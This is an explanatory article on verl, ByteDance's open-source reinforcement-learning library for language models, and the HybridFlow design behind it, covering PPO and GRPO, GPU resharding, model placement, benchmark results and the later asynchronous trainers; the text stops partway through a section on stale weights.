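# verl and HybridFlow: ByteDance's open-source framework for reinforcement learning on language models

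## What is verl, and what problem was it built to solve?

verl, short for Volcano Engine Reinforcement Learning, is an open-source library for training large language models by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces responses, receives scores for them and then changes so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Volcano Engine is the cloud-computing business of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. According to ByteDance's *verl 0.8.0* (2026), the package page for a release of June 2026, the company's Seed team, which develops its AI models, started the library, and a community of contributors maintains it. The software directory ecosyste.ms gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the code.

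verl is the public version of HybridFlow, a research system developed jointly by ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) described the system in *HybridFlow*, which they posted in September 2024, a month after EuroSys, a conference on computer systems, had accepted it. The first author, Guangming Sheng, was a student at the university and an intern at ByteDance. ByteDance's *Up to 20 times higher throughput!* (2024) announced the public release of the code on 1 November. The conference took place in Rotterdam from 30 March to 3 April 2025.

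HybridFlow addressed an engineering problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers used to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. RLHF runs several large models at once on a cluster of GPUs, and these models do different work and pass data to one another. By 2024 several open-source programs could run RLHF, but Sheng and colleagues thought they wasted hardware and were hard to adapt to new algorithms.

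### One iteration of RLHF

In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons to score new responses in people's place. The standard algorithm for learning from the scores is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which usually needs four models and repeats three stages.

The first stage is generation, also called rollout. The actor, which is the language model in training, generates a response to each prompt in a batch, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In the second stage, three other models process the finished responses, each in a single pass. The reward model scores each response. The reference model, usually a frozen copy of the actor from before reinforcement learning began, computes the probability of each token under those earlier weights. The critic estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. In the third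 stage, the training program uses the responses and the three models' outputs to update the weights of the actor and the critic. The next iteration starts with the updated actor.

The reference model is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. An actor trained against it without restraint can drift into text that scores well and that people would dislike. PPO therefore subtracts a penalty. In the notation of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, the reward at token $t$ is

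$$r_t = r_\varphi - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\pi_{ref}(o_t)}$$

where $r_\varphi$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ and $\pi_{ref}(o_t)$ are the probabilities that the actor and the reference model assign to the token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The critic provides a baseline. From its estimates and the rewards, PPO computes an advantage $A_t$ for each token, a measure of how much better the response turned out than the critic expected. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. PPO maximises the average of

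$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, which limits how far a single batch can move the actor.

A critic is expensive. It is typically about as large as the actor, and it is hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the last token while the critic has to be accurate at every one. *DeepSeekMath* introduced an algorithm without it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The actor writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

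$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in the first response gets an advantage of +1. If all four responses had earned the same reward, every difference from the mean would be zero, and the actor would learn nothing from that prompt's rewards.

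*OR Else* (2026) points out that the group size and the convention for the standard deviation matter in practice. Software that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squared differences gets a standard deviation of 0.58 in this example, and advantages of ±0.87. Dividing by the standard deviation also biases training towards prompts with lopsided results. In a group of 64 with a single correct response, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so dividing by it magnifies differences eightfold, compared with twofold in an evenly split group. Some researchers therefore skip the division, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this weakens the signal from hard prompts that the actor only occasionally gets right.

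GRPO removes one large model from the training system but adds a lot of generation. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question.

### Why training and generation want different layouts

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 GB. The GPUs in Sheng and colleagues' cluster held 80 GB each, so a model of that size has to be spread over several of them, and there are three basic ways of sharing the work:

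- Data parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch.
- Tensor parallelism cuts the large matrices inside each layer into shards, so that several GPUs compute one layer together and exchange partial results.
- Pipeline parallelism assigns successive blocks of layers to different GPUs, which pass their outputs down the line.

Combining all three is called 3D parallelism. ZeRO is a form of data parallelism that saves memory by splitting the stored model among the copies, which fetch missing parts from one another as needed.

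Training and generation load a GPU in different ways. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 256-token prompts and 256-token responses, where generation accounts for only about a fifth of the arithmetic but can take a large part of the time. The actor runs once for every new token, and each run reads the weights from memory but does little computation with them, so generation is limited by memory speed. Training processes all 512 tokens of a sample together, so it is limited by how fast the GPU can calculate. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) profiled PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model and found that generation took 80% of the total time.

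The two stages also need different amounts of memory. Training has to store a gradient for every parameter, plus the running averages that the optimizer uses to set the size of each step. At the precision Sheng and colleagues used, training needs at least 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB for a 70B model, which exceeds the combined memory of twelve of their GPUs. Generation needs the 140 GB of weights and a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that they don't have to be recomputed at every step.

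Training works better with the model split into many pieces, while generation works better with fewer pieces and more copies. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a 7B model on eight GPUs, which might be split eight ways for training but can generate faster as four copies, each split in two. Using both layouts requires resharding, which means redistributing the weights across the GPUs each time the system switches between training and generation.

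For a 70B actor, this means transferring 140 GB of weights in every iteration. Sheng and colleagues report that the transfer took up to 36.4% of the iteration when training and generation ran on separate GPUs. In Hu and colleagues' 70B benchmark, synchronising the weights took 112 seconds out of 4,489, or 2.5%. The share depends heavily on how long the rest of the iteration takes, so the transfer becomes a serious bottleneck once the rest is fast.

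### One controller or many

A program also has to coordinate all these GPUs, and there were two established ways to write it. In a single-controller program, one process directs all the others. Because that process manages the whole computation, a researcher can write the algorithm as an ordinary script that generates responses, scores them and updates the model. The drawback is dispatch overhead, the time it takes to send out instructions. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) explains that a central controller has to reach its workers over the datacenter network, which is typically ten times slower than the link between a processor and the accelerator chips in the same machine. This overhead was tolerable in older reinforcement-learning frameworks such as RLlib because their neural networks were at most a few hundred megabytes. A large language model can involve billions of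 separate operations, and a controller that dispatches each one remotely will leave expensive hardware idle.

A controller can hide much of this delay by issuing instructions ahead of time instead of waiting for earlier results. Barham and colleagues at Google did this in their Pathways system and kept 2,048 TPU chips almost fully busy. But Pathways was closed-source software for Google's own chips, and it focused mainly on training one model at a time.

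The alternative is a multi-controller program, in which every device runs its own copy of the code and coordinates with its peers. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, works this way, and so did the RLHF systems of 2024. Dispatching instructions adds little overhead because they stay inside the machine. But RLHF is hard to program this way because no single process controls the whole workflow. The actor's program must contain explicit commands to send its responses to the critic and the reward model, and their programs must contain matching commands to receive them at the right point. As a result, the code for communication is closely intertwined with the code for computation.

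This causes the most trouble when someone wants to try a new algorithm. ReMax, an alternative to PPO, has no critic but needs a second round of generation. Safe-RLHF adds a fifth model that scores responses for safety. These are small changes to the algorithm, but in multi-controller code, changing one model's inputs can mean rewriting the program of every model connected to it. HybridFlow uses a single controller between the models, where there are few instructions to send, and multiple controllers inside each one.

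### The systems of 2024

Sheng and colleagues compared their design with three open-source frameworks, which verl's description also credits as inspirations. Microsoft developed DeepSpeed-Chat. OpenRLHF came from an independent team with contributors from several Chinese companies, including Xibin Wu of ByteDance, who also co-wrote the HybridFlow paper. NVIDIA built the third, NeMo-Aligner (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), to run on more than a thousand GPUs. The HybridFlow paper classifies them as follows.

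| System | Where the four models run | The actor's weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | All on the same GPUs, taking turns | One copy, resharded from ZeRO for training to tensor parallelism for generation |
| OpenRLHF | Each on its own GPUs | Two copies, ZeRO for training and tensor parallelism for generation |
| NeMo-Aligner | Actor with reference model; critic with reward model | One copy, with the same 3D layout in both stages |

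DeepSpeed-Chat already gave one actor two layouts. Sheng and colleagues criticized its method of switching between them, which gathered parameters from every GPU in the system and used a lot of memory and bandwidth for large models. Hu and colleagues objected that four models sharing each GPU left too little memory to generate many responses at once, and generation is slow in small batches.

OpenRLHF therefore put the models on separate GPUs and used vLLM, a specialised engine with its own copy of the actor, for generation. In Hu and colleagues' test with 70B models on 32 GPUs, OpenRLHF took 4,489 seconds to process a batch of 1,024 prompts, compared with 10,407 for a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned themselves. Sheng and colleagues objected that the second copy of the weights takes up memory and needs constant synchronisation, and that the other three models' GPUs are idle while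 the actor generates text. The table is a little unfair to OpenRLHF here, because users could put the actor on the same GPUs as the reference model, and the critic on the same GPUs as the reward model. The sample command for a 70B model in Hu and colleagues' paper does this.

NeMo-Aligner left GPUs idle during generation in the same way, but its larger problem was that generation was slow. It used the same layout for generation as for training, and the version that Sheng and colleagues tested, 0.2.0, had no KV cache. Generation took up to 81.2% of the time in each iteration. This criticism soon became outdated, because the design that Shen and colleagues describe uses NVIDIA's own inference engine, TensorRT-LLM, and reshards the actor to pure tensor parallelism for generation when memory allows. Even so, in their run with 70B models on twelve machines, generation took 36 of the 54 seconds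 in each step.

Sheng and colleagues' broader objection to all three was that each had its placement of the models built in. Whether the models should share GPUs or run on separate ones depends on the sizes of the models and the cluster, but a user who wanted another arrangement had to rewrite how the models started up and passed data to one another. The paper also states that existing frameworks supported only PPO, although its own benchmarks include ReMax and Safe-RLHF running on OpenRLHF.

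## How does HybridFlow work, and how much faster was it?

HybridFlow uses a single controller to coordinate the models and multiple controllers to run the computation inside each one. The single controller starts each step, and the GPUs running the model coordinate the work within that step among themselves. The single controller does little work because a PPO iteration has only six steps at its level: one generates responses, three run the other models on those responses, and two train the actor and the critic.

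### Following a batch from actor to critic

HybridFlow represents each model as a Python class. The actor's class has methods for generating responses, computing token probabilities and updating the weights. These methods contain the code that divides the work among GPUs, which developers can largely reuse from existing training software such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. Developers can therefore switch a model from 3D parallelism to ZeRO without changing the script that runs the algorithm.

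The difficult part is moving data between two models that divide their work differently. Each method therefore has a transfer protocol, with one function to distribute its input and another to collect its output. In the protocol for 3D parallelism, the distribute function splits a batch among the model's copies and gives every GPU in a copy that copy's whole share. The collect function takes output from one GPU per copy, in the last pipeline stage, because the other GPUs have either no output or a duplicate. HybridFlow came with eight protocols, and users can write their own.

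Suppose there are four copies of the actor, two copies of the critic, and a batch of 1,024 prompts. The controller calls the actor's generation method, and the distribute function gives each actor copy 256 prompts. The call returns immediately with futures, which are placeholders for results that don't exist yet. The actor's collect function gathers these placeholders, and the controller passes them to the critic, whose distribute function assigns 512 responses to each critic copy. Once the actor has finished, the critic's GPUs fetch their shares directly from the actor's GPUs.

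In this design the controller handles only the placeholders, called futures. The responses and the numbers that go with every token add up to a lot of data, and one machine's network connection would soon become a bottleneck if all of it passed through the controller. Futures also let the controller issue calls ahead of time. A model with its own GPUs starts as soon as its inputs are ready, while models that share GPUs run in the order of the calls.

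The released library worked differently. Zhang's *HybridFlow Programming Guide*, a page of verl's documentation, explains that the controller splits each batch, sends the pieces to the workers, and collects and joins the results. Zhang lists the extra communication as a disadvantage and warns that the controller process needs a lot of memory.

This overhead can be large. In *DistFlow*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) timed one GRPO step in verl on 32 GPUs, with eight responses per prompt and a sequence length of 8,192 tokens. Dispatching data took 83 of the 192 seconds, and computation took 80. Wang and colleagues were presenting a competing framework, but verl's developers also described the controller's double role as a major limitation when they announced version 0.7 in January 2026. That version introduced an experimental component to carry the data separately.

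### Changing the algorithm

With the communication hidden inside the methods, PPO becomes a short loop. This is a simplified version of the code in the HybridFlow paper:

```python
for prompts in dataloader:
    batch = actor.generate_sequences(prompts)
    batch = critic.compute_values(batch)        # ReMax: delete
    batch = reference.compute_log_prob(batch)
    batch = reward.compute_reward(batch)
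    batch = compute_advantages(batch)
    critic.update_critic(batch)                 # ReMax: delete
    actor.update_actor(batch)
```

For ReMax, both critic lines go, and the second round of generation runs with random sampling turned off, which helps to reduce the noise in the updates. Safe-RLHF keeps everything in the loop and adds its safety scorer, called the cost model, and a loss on ordinary pre-training text:

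```python
# ReMax: add a second generation pass
baseline = actor.generate_sequences(prompts, do_sample=False)

# Safe-RLHF: create a cost model, apply it, add the extra loss
cost = RewardWorker(cost_config, resource_pool)
batch = cost.compute_cost(batch)
batch["pretrain_loss"] = actor.compute_loss(pretrain_batch)
```

The cost model can reuse the reward model's class because both take a response and return a score. Sheng and colleagues count eight lines of code for PPO and five more for Safe-RLHF. These counts slightly understate the work because they cover only the order of the steps. A researcher still has to write each algorithm's formulas for the advantages and losses, but these are plain numerical code, and adding them doesn't require changes to the other models' programs.

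The reward line can also call an ordinary program. Sheng and colleagues suggested replacing the reward model with a sandbox that runs generated code against tests, or with a function that checks the answer to a math problem.

### Regrouping the GPUs

HybridFlow's 3D-HybridEngine switches the actor between training and generation. Both stages use the same GPUs and weights, and the engine changes only how the weights are divided among the GPUs.

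For example, four GPUs might each hold a quarter of the actor during training, while generation needs two copies of the actor, each split across two GPUs. The usual method splits each copy across neighbouring GPUs, so GPUs 1 and 2 hold one copy and GPUs 3 and 4 hold the other. HybridFlow instead pairs GPU 1 with GPU 3, and GPU 2 with GPU 4.

| GPU | Quarter held in training | Quarters needed, usual grouping | Quarters needed, HybridFlow |
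|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

With the usual grouping, GPUs 2 and 3 don't use their own quarters during generation but still have to keep them for the next round of training, which takes extra memory. With HybridFlow's grouping, every GPU already has half of what it needs. GPUs 1 and 2 swap quarters, GPUs 3 and 4 do the same, and the two swaps can happen at the same time.

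Let $M$ be the size of the actor's weights. Training uses $p$ pipeline stages, $t$ tensor shards and $d$ copies, written $p$-$t$-$d$. Generation uses $p_g$ stages and $t_g$ shards, so each training copy becomes $pt/(p_g t_g)$ generation copies. The table gives Sheng and colleagues' formulas for the volume of weights each GPU receives, with figures for a 7B model ($M$ = 14 GB) on 16 GPUs, using 1-8-2 training groups and two tensor shards for generation.

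| Method | Volume received | In the example | Peak memory for weights | Redundant weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | $\frac{tpd-1}{tpd}M$ | 13.1 GB | 14 GB | 0.9 GB |
| Usual grouping | $\frac{tp-1}{tp}M$ | 12.25 GB | 14 GB | 1.75 GB |
| HybridFlow | $\frac{tp-t_gp_g}{t_gp_gtp}M$ | 5.25 GB | 7 GB | 0 |

With HybridFlow, each GPU holds an eighth of the model during training, or 1.75 GB, and needs half of it for generation, or 7 GB. It gets the remaining 5.25 GB from three other GPUs. The first two methods in the table have higher peak memory use because every GPU first assembles the whole model and then discards the parts it doesn't need.

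HybridFlow's advantage over DeepSpeed-Chat in this example is larger than the difference in data volume suggests, because HybridFlow can also use faster links. DeepSpeed-Chat gathers weights from all 16 GPUs, which fill two machines, and the network between machines in Sheng and colleagues' cluster carried 25 GB per second. HybridFlow exchanges weights only within groups of four GPUs, which can be in the same machine, where the links run at 600 GB per second.

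HybridFlow cut the measured time for this switch by an average of 55.2%, or 11.7 seconds. The largest reduction, against OpenRLHF with 70B models, was 89.1%, or 78.2 seconds, which implies a fall from about 88 seconds to under 10. The time also stayed roughly constant as the cluster grew. The formula predicts this because it doesn't include $d$, the number of training copies.

Resharding is worthwhile only if it saves more time in generation than the transfer takes. Sheng and colleagues tested this on 16 GPUs with the same training groups as in the example. Keeping the eight-way split for generation would require no transfer, but switching to a two-way split cut the 7B model's generation latency by 60.3%, making generation about two and a half times as fast. For a 13B model, a four-way split was best and cut latency by 36.4%. Keeping a full copy of the model on each GPU brought no further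 gain. By the formula, it would raise the 7B model's transfer to 12.25 GB, and each GPU would also have to hold a larger KV cache.

### Which models should share GPUs

HybridFlow lets users assign each model to a pool of GPUs. Models in the same pool take turns, and models in different pools can run at the same time. PPO's four models can be grouped in 15 ways, from all four together to each one alone, and each grouping allows many ways to divide up the GPUs.

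Sheng and colleagues wrote a search program to choose among them before training starts. For each grouping, it works out the smallest number of GPUs that can hold each pool's models, then goes through the possible allocations from there. For each allocation, it looks for the fastest way to split each model, using formulas that estimate running times without running anything. The estimated time for an iteration is

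$$T = \sum_{s} \max_{g} \sum_{m \in g} t_{m,s}$$

where $t_{m,s}$ is the time that model $m$ needs in stage $s$ (generation, preparation or training) and $g$ is a pool. Times add up within a pool, and each stage lasts as long as its slowest pool. The search took at most half an hour, which is little compared with training runs that last days.

The formula helps explain when putting models on separate GPUs saves time. Suppose the actor and the critic each take 10 seconds to train on the full cluster, so training them in turn takes 20 seconds. If each gets half the cluster and takes twice as long, training them at the same time still takes 20 seconds, and the critic's half is also idle while the actor generates. Separation helps only when a model takes much less than twice as long on half the GPUs, which happens when the full cluster is too big for the batch.

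The experiments fit this explanation. With four models of equal size, putting all of them on the same GPUs was fastest on clusters of 16 to 64 GPUs. On 96 GPUs with 13B models, and on 96 to 128 GPUs with 34B models, putting the actor and reference model on one half of the GPUs and the critic and reward model on the other half was better. With 13B models on 128 GPUs, separating all four was best, with 64 GPUs for the actor, 32 for the critic and 16 for each of the others. The batch size stayed the same, so each GPU had less work as the cluster grew.

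Sheng and colleagues also paired a 13B actor and reference model with a 70B critic and reward model. On up to 64 GPUs, having all four models share every GPU was still 44.8% faster on average than the alternatives. On 128 GPUs, the search instead gave the critic 64 GPUs of its own and put the other three models on the rest. This is good evidence for making placement adjustable, because every arrangement ran on the same software and only the placement changed.

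According to Tong's *verl Tutorial*, the released library by default runs all the models one after another in a single pool. That matches the paper's result for small clusters, and users with larger clusters can change the assignment.

The search assumes that all the GPUs are identical. Sheng and colleagues expected it to be easy to extend to mixed hardware by changing the time estimates. In *HetRL*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system on top of verl for clusters with different GPUs and network speeds. They had to search many more possible plans, down to which GPU gets which piece of a model. Given enough time, their search found better plans than verl's algorithm, mainly because its estimates took the differences between GPUs into account. Another open framework, RLinf, bases its choice on measurements instead, using profiling data that users collect before they run the tool (RLinf,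 *Auto Placement*).

### The speed comparison

Sheng and colleagues ran their main comparison on 128 A100 GPUs across 16 machines. They trained Llama models of 7B to 70B parameters with PPO, ReMax and Safe-RLHF, using the same size for every model in a run. Each batch had 1,024 prompts of 1,024 tokens, and each response was also 1,024 tokens, so one iteration processed about 2.1 million tokens. They calculated throughput by dividing that number by the iteration time, and averaged it over five iterations after ten for warm-up.

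HybridFlow was faster in every configuration. These are the results for PPO:

| Baseline | Version | Average speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 0.14.0 | 3.67× | 7.84× |
| OpenRLHF | 0.2.5 | 3.25× | 5.93× |
| NeMo-Aligner | 0.2.0 | 12.52× | 20.57× |

The paper reports speedups of 1.53× to 20.57× across all three algorithms. The smallest was for ReMax with 7B models on 128 GPUs, where OpenRLHF was the closest competitor. On the same cluster, HybridFlow's speedup over OpenRLHF was 1.68× for PPO and 1.71× for Safe-RLHF. OpenRLHF did relatively well on large clusters, where separating the models wastes less. HybridFlow's throughput grew about two-thirds as fast as the number of GPUs.

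The 20.57× speedup at the top of the range owes more to NeMo-Aligner, which ran without a KV cache, than to HybridFlow. The missing cache can't explain the entire gap, though. Generation took at most 81.2% of each NeMo-Aligner iteration, so at least 18.8% went on other work. In the 20.57× case, that 18.8% alone is 3.9 times as long as HybridFlow's whole iteration. Still, the average speedups of 3.25× and 3.67× over the other two systems are a better guide to what HybridFlow achieved in 2024.

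Even those averages combine several causes. HybridFlow's lead was largest with 70B models, averaging 9.64×. Sheng and colleagues attribute this partly to faster resharding and partly to DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF training with ZeRO, which sends a lot of data between machines when the model is large. HybridFlow's flexible design made it easy to use 3D parallelism from Megatron-LM instead, but Megatron-LM already existed, and another framework could have gained some of the same speed by adopting it. The tests of placement and of generation splits are more informative about HybridFlow's own ideas because they change one thing at a time.

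The speedups also can't be compared directly with those reported for other frameworks. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists HybridFlow's range next to the gains reported for three later systems, but cautions that the baselines, cluster sizes and chips differ. Sheng and colleagues' comparisons all measure how quickly HybridFlow processes a batch, so they don't show whether the trained models are equally good.

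The most artificial feature of the test was that every response was exactly 1,024 tokens long. Real responses vary in length, and some inference engines use continuous batching, which starts a new response as soon as another one ends. Sheng and colleagues thought some of the baselines might lack this feature, so they fixed the length to make the comparison fair. This may have worked against HybridFlow, whose generation engine, vLLM, has continuous batching. But it also hid a weakness of sharing GPUs between generation and training, because all the responses finished at about the same time. Training can't start until the last response in the batch is complete, so when lengths vary, a few very long responses can leave most of the cluster idle.

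## How did verl change for reasoning models and agents?

The HybridFlow benchmarks used four large models and responses of exactly 1,024 tokens. Developers train reasoning models differently. These models write out their working before they answer, and they train on problems whose answers a program can check. That program replaces the reward model, as the HybridFlow paper had suggested, and GRPO needs no critic. Only the actor and sometimes a reference model remain, so developers gain less from arranging models on a cluster and more from generating responses quickly.

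Generation also became harder to organise. Some problems need much longer responses than others, up to 28,000 tokens in verl's tests with a 7B model. Agents add pauses, because they write a command, wait for a tool to run it, read the result and write again. Their tasks also differ in how many commands and tests they need, according to *Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the documentation of the companion project Uni-Agent, which describes a training run with 100 turns.

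For example, in a hypothetical synchronous batch, eight GPUs each generate one response. Seven responses finish after 2 minutes, and the eighth takes 10. Training can't start until minute 10, so seven GPUs are idle for 8 minutes each, which wastes 56 of the 80 GPU-minutes, or 70%. Eight more GPUs wouldn't help much, because the model generates the long response one token at a time.

The measurements in verl's *Recipe* for fully asynchronous training are consistent with the slowest responses holding up synchronous training. Training a 7B model synchronously for 400 steps took 41 hours 32 minutes on 64 GPUs and 40 hours 48 minutes on 128, so doubling the number of GPUs saved 44 minutes. Response lengths may have differed between the two runs, in which case the slowest responses don't fully explain why the saving was so small.

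### Generation as a server

In the original design, the controller gave the generation engine a whole batch and waited for all of it to come back. This mode, called SPMD (single program, multiple data), works well for single answers but badly for agents, because the GPU sits idle while a conversation waits for a tool, when it could be working on other conversations.

verl (2025) introduced an alternative as a beta feature in version 0.5, in July 2025. With version 0.7, in January 2026, verl's developers removed the SPMD mode for generation and made the alternative the default. The generation engine now runs as a server, like the ones behind chatbots. It receives requests one at a time and batches whichever ones are waiting. verl can also use standard inference engines, such as vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, without changing their internals.

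A component called AgentLoop sends the requests. This sketch shows the idea for an agent with tools:

```python
async def run(conversation):
    while True:
        reply = await server.generate(conversation)
        conversation += reply
        if not has_tool_call(reply):
            return conversation
        conversation += await run_tool(reply)
```

At each `await`, the program can work on other conversations until the result arrives. verl includes one loop for single answers and one for tool use. Users can write their own loops, for example to run an agent that repairs software or operates a graphical interface.

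### Interchangeable engines

Version 0.7 also put a common interface in front of the training software. It has methods for loading a model, running a batch forwards and backwards, and applying the optimizer's update. The code that runs the algorithm stays the same whichever engine carries out these steps. The developers describe the choice as a trade-off between speed and how soon a new model works:

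| Engine | Speed | Wait for support of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| FSDP, PyTorch's counterpart to ZeRO | Medium, but low for mixture-of-experts models | None |
| VeOmni | Medium | About a week |
| Megatron-Core | High | A few weeks to a month |

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token.

Another new part, the checkpoint engine, sends updated weights to generation GPUs that are separate from the training GPUs. It streams them one tensor at a time, so the receiving side can start before the transfer is complete. In verl's test with a 235-billion-parameter model on 64 training GPUs and 64 generation GPUs, it cut the transfer time from 58.6 to 23.7 seconds. For a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs of each kind, the time fell from 15.8 to 4.4 seconds.

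Through these changes, verl kept its 2024 combination of single and multiple controllers and its pools of GPUs. Its developers deprecated the old classes that wrapped FSDP and Megatron in version 0.8, in June 2026.

verl came to rely much less on HybridFlow's method of regrouping GPUs, which depended on one shared set of weights. Since version 0.7.1, verl has run vLLM in a separate process even when training and generation share GPUs, and has passed the weights between processes through GPU memory. When the two stages run on different GPUs, there is nothing to regroup, and the launch script for fully asynchronous training turns the hybrid engine off.

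### Taking the data out of the controller

Critics of the single controller object more to sending all the data through one process than to having that process give all the instructions. DistFlow had already measured how much time this could take in verl, and OpenBMB's Meshy project made the same objection in September 2026. verl's developers agreed and named two trends that made the problem worse. Training on images, video and audio involves much larger batches. Router replay, a technique for mixture-of-experts models, also produces large records, because it stores which experts processed each token during generation so that training can use the same ones.

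The developers had first tried to solve the problem with the shared object store in Ray, the library that runs verl's processes across machines. It performed poorly because it wasn't optimised for tensors and couldn't fetch individual columns of a batch. They then tried TransferQueue, the separate data store that version 0.7 introduced as an experiment. The controller now sends each worker an instruction and a short description of the batch. The worker fetches the columns it needs from TransferQueue, does its computation and puts the results back.

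This brings the library closer to the HybridFlow paper, in which the controller handled only placeholders. Version 0.8 introduced a synchronous trainer built on TransferQueue, and verl's release notes report a speedup of up to 2× in multimodal training on 128 GPUs. That workload is unusually data-heavy, so training on text alone has less to gain.

### Three ways to schedule the work

TransferQueue speeds up data transfer, but a synchronous trainer must still wait for the longest response. verl's other two trainers reduce this wait by generating and training at the same time on separate GPUs. The drawback is that the actor learns from responses that older versions of its weights produced.

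| Trainer | Mechanism | Reported speed gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Generation and training take turns, usually on the same GPUs | Baseline | GPUs idle until the longest response is complete |
| One-step-off-policy | The next batch is in generation while the actor trains on the current one | 23% to 40% | Responses come from weights one step old |
| Fully asynchronous | Responses stream to the trainer as they become ready | 1.6× to 2.7× | Weights of several ages, and less stable training |

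The one-step trainer generates the next batch while it trains on the current one. In verl's test with FSDP, the synchronous version spent 321 seconds of each 749-second step on generation. The one-step version waited 45 seconds for its next batch, and a step took 520 seconds. Total training time fell from 19 hours 18 minutes to 15 hours 34 minutes with FSDP, and from 18 hours 21 minutes to 13 hours 6 minutes with Megatron. Accuracy did not clearly suffer, since three of the four figures from the two pairs of runs were higher with the one-step trainer and one was slightly lower. But this trainer still handles whole batches, so a single response that takes longer than a training step can delay the next step.

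The fully asynchronous trainer has no such fixed batch. A queue collects each sample, meaning a prompt with its group of responses, and the trainer starts an update once it has enough of them. After a set number of updates, it sends new weights to the generation GPUs. A staleness threshold limits how far generation can run ahead. Between two transfers, the generation side may start at most

$$n = (1+s)N - k$$

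samples, where $N$ is the number that the trainer uses between transfers, $s$ is the threshold and $k$ is the number of surplus samples from the previous round. In the 7B experiments $N$ was 512 and $s$ was 0.5. With no surplus, the limit is 768, enough for the current round and half of the next. If 256 samples are left over, the limit in the next round falls to 512.

An option called partial rollout also removes the wait for unfinished responses when new weights arrive. The generation engine interrupts the responses, loads the weights and continues where it left off. The beginning and end of one response can therefore come from different versions of the actor. The agent loop saves its state when interrupted, so it doesn't have to repeat earlier tool calls.

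verl's documentation reports these results for complete runs, with the same total number of GPUs in each comparison:

| Task | GPUs | Synchronous | Fully asynchronous | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics, 400 steps | 32 | 89 h 5 min | 33 h 26 min | 2.66× |
| 7B, mathematics, 400 steps | 64 | 41 h 32 min | 21 h 40 min | 1.92× |
| 7B, mathematics, 400 steps | 128 | 40 h 48 min | 17 h 22 min | 2.35× |
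| 30B, mathematics, 400 steps | 128 | 59 h 39 min | 34 h 41 min | 1.72× |
| 7B with tools, 200 steps | 32 | 22 h 28 min | 14 h 4 min | 1.60× |

The 30B model gained less, partly because its responses were limited to 8,000 tokens, which shortened the wait for the slowest ones. The developers also thought their division of 96 GPUs for generation and 32 for training was far from ideal. By July 2026, verl's *Dynamic Resource Scheduling for Fully-Async Training* described a more flexible division that lets idle training GPUs help with generation.

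Streaming provides much of the speedup even without stale surplus samples. On 128 GPUs, streaming with a threshold of zero cut the 7B run from 40 hours 48 minutes to 25 hours 53 minutes. Raising the threshold to 0.1 and turning on partial rollout cut it to just under 20 hours. A threshold of 0.3 brought it down to 17 hours 20 minutes, and 0.5 saved no more time. The developers recommend keeping the threshold below 1.

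The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, the synchronous 7B run on 128 GPUs peaked at 35.7% and ended at 29.6%, while the asynchronous run peaked at 35.2% and ended at 30.9%. Accuracy varied more within each run than between them, so the test could easily miss a small loss. The run with a threshold of zero peaked at only 28.4%, although it used fresher samples than the other asynchronous runs, which also suggests a lot of noise. In the tool-use experiment, final scores on AIME 2025 were nearly equal, at 20.6% for synchronous training and 20.4% for asynchronous.

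Instability is a clearer drawback. The developers saw response lengths change unpredictably late in training. Giving the trainer samples in smaller portions should have reduced waiting, but it made responses longer. Running 300 steps took 17 hours 36 minutes with the smallest portions and 10 hours 53 minutes with the largest.

Asynchronous training started as an add-on and became part of the main library around version 0.9. The main goals for that version in the January 2026 roadmap were to merge the fully asynchronous trainer, remove the old training workers and support models that combine text with other media. In November, verl's *One-step-off training* directed users to a new V1 asynchronous trainer in the main library. The one-step trainer had moved to a separate collection of recipes, which depends on the older V0 trainer in version 0.9.1. *Diffusion V1 training*, a guide from verl's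 companion project for image and video models, verl-omni, describes a V1 trainer that moves data through TransferQueue and a replay buffer, which stores samples waiting for training.

### Stale weights and mismatched probabilities

In practice, the probability ratio that PPO and GRPO use mixes two effects:

$$\frac{\pi^{train}_{new}}{\pi^{gen}_{old}} = \frac{\pi^{train}_{new}}{\pi^{train}_{old}} \times \frac{\pi^{train}_{old}}{\pi^{gen}_{old}}$$

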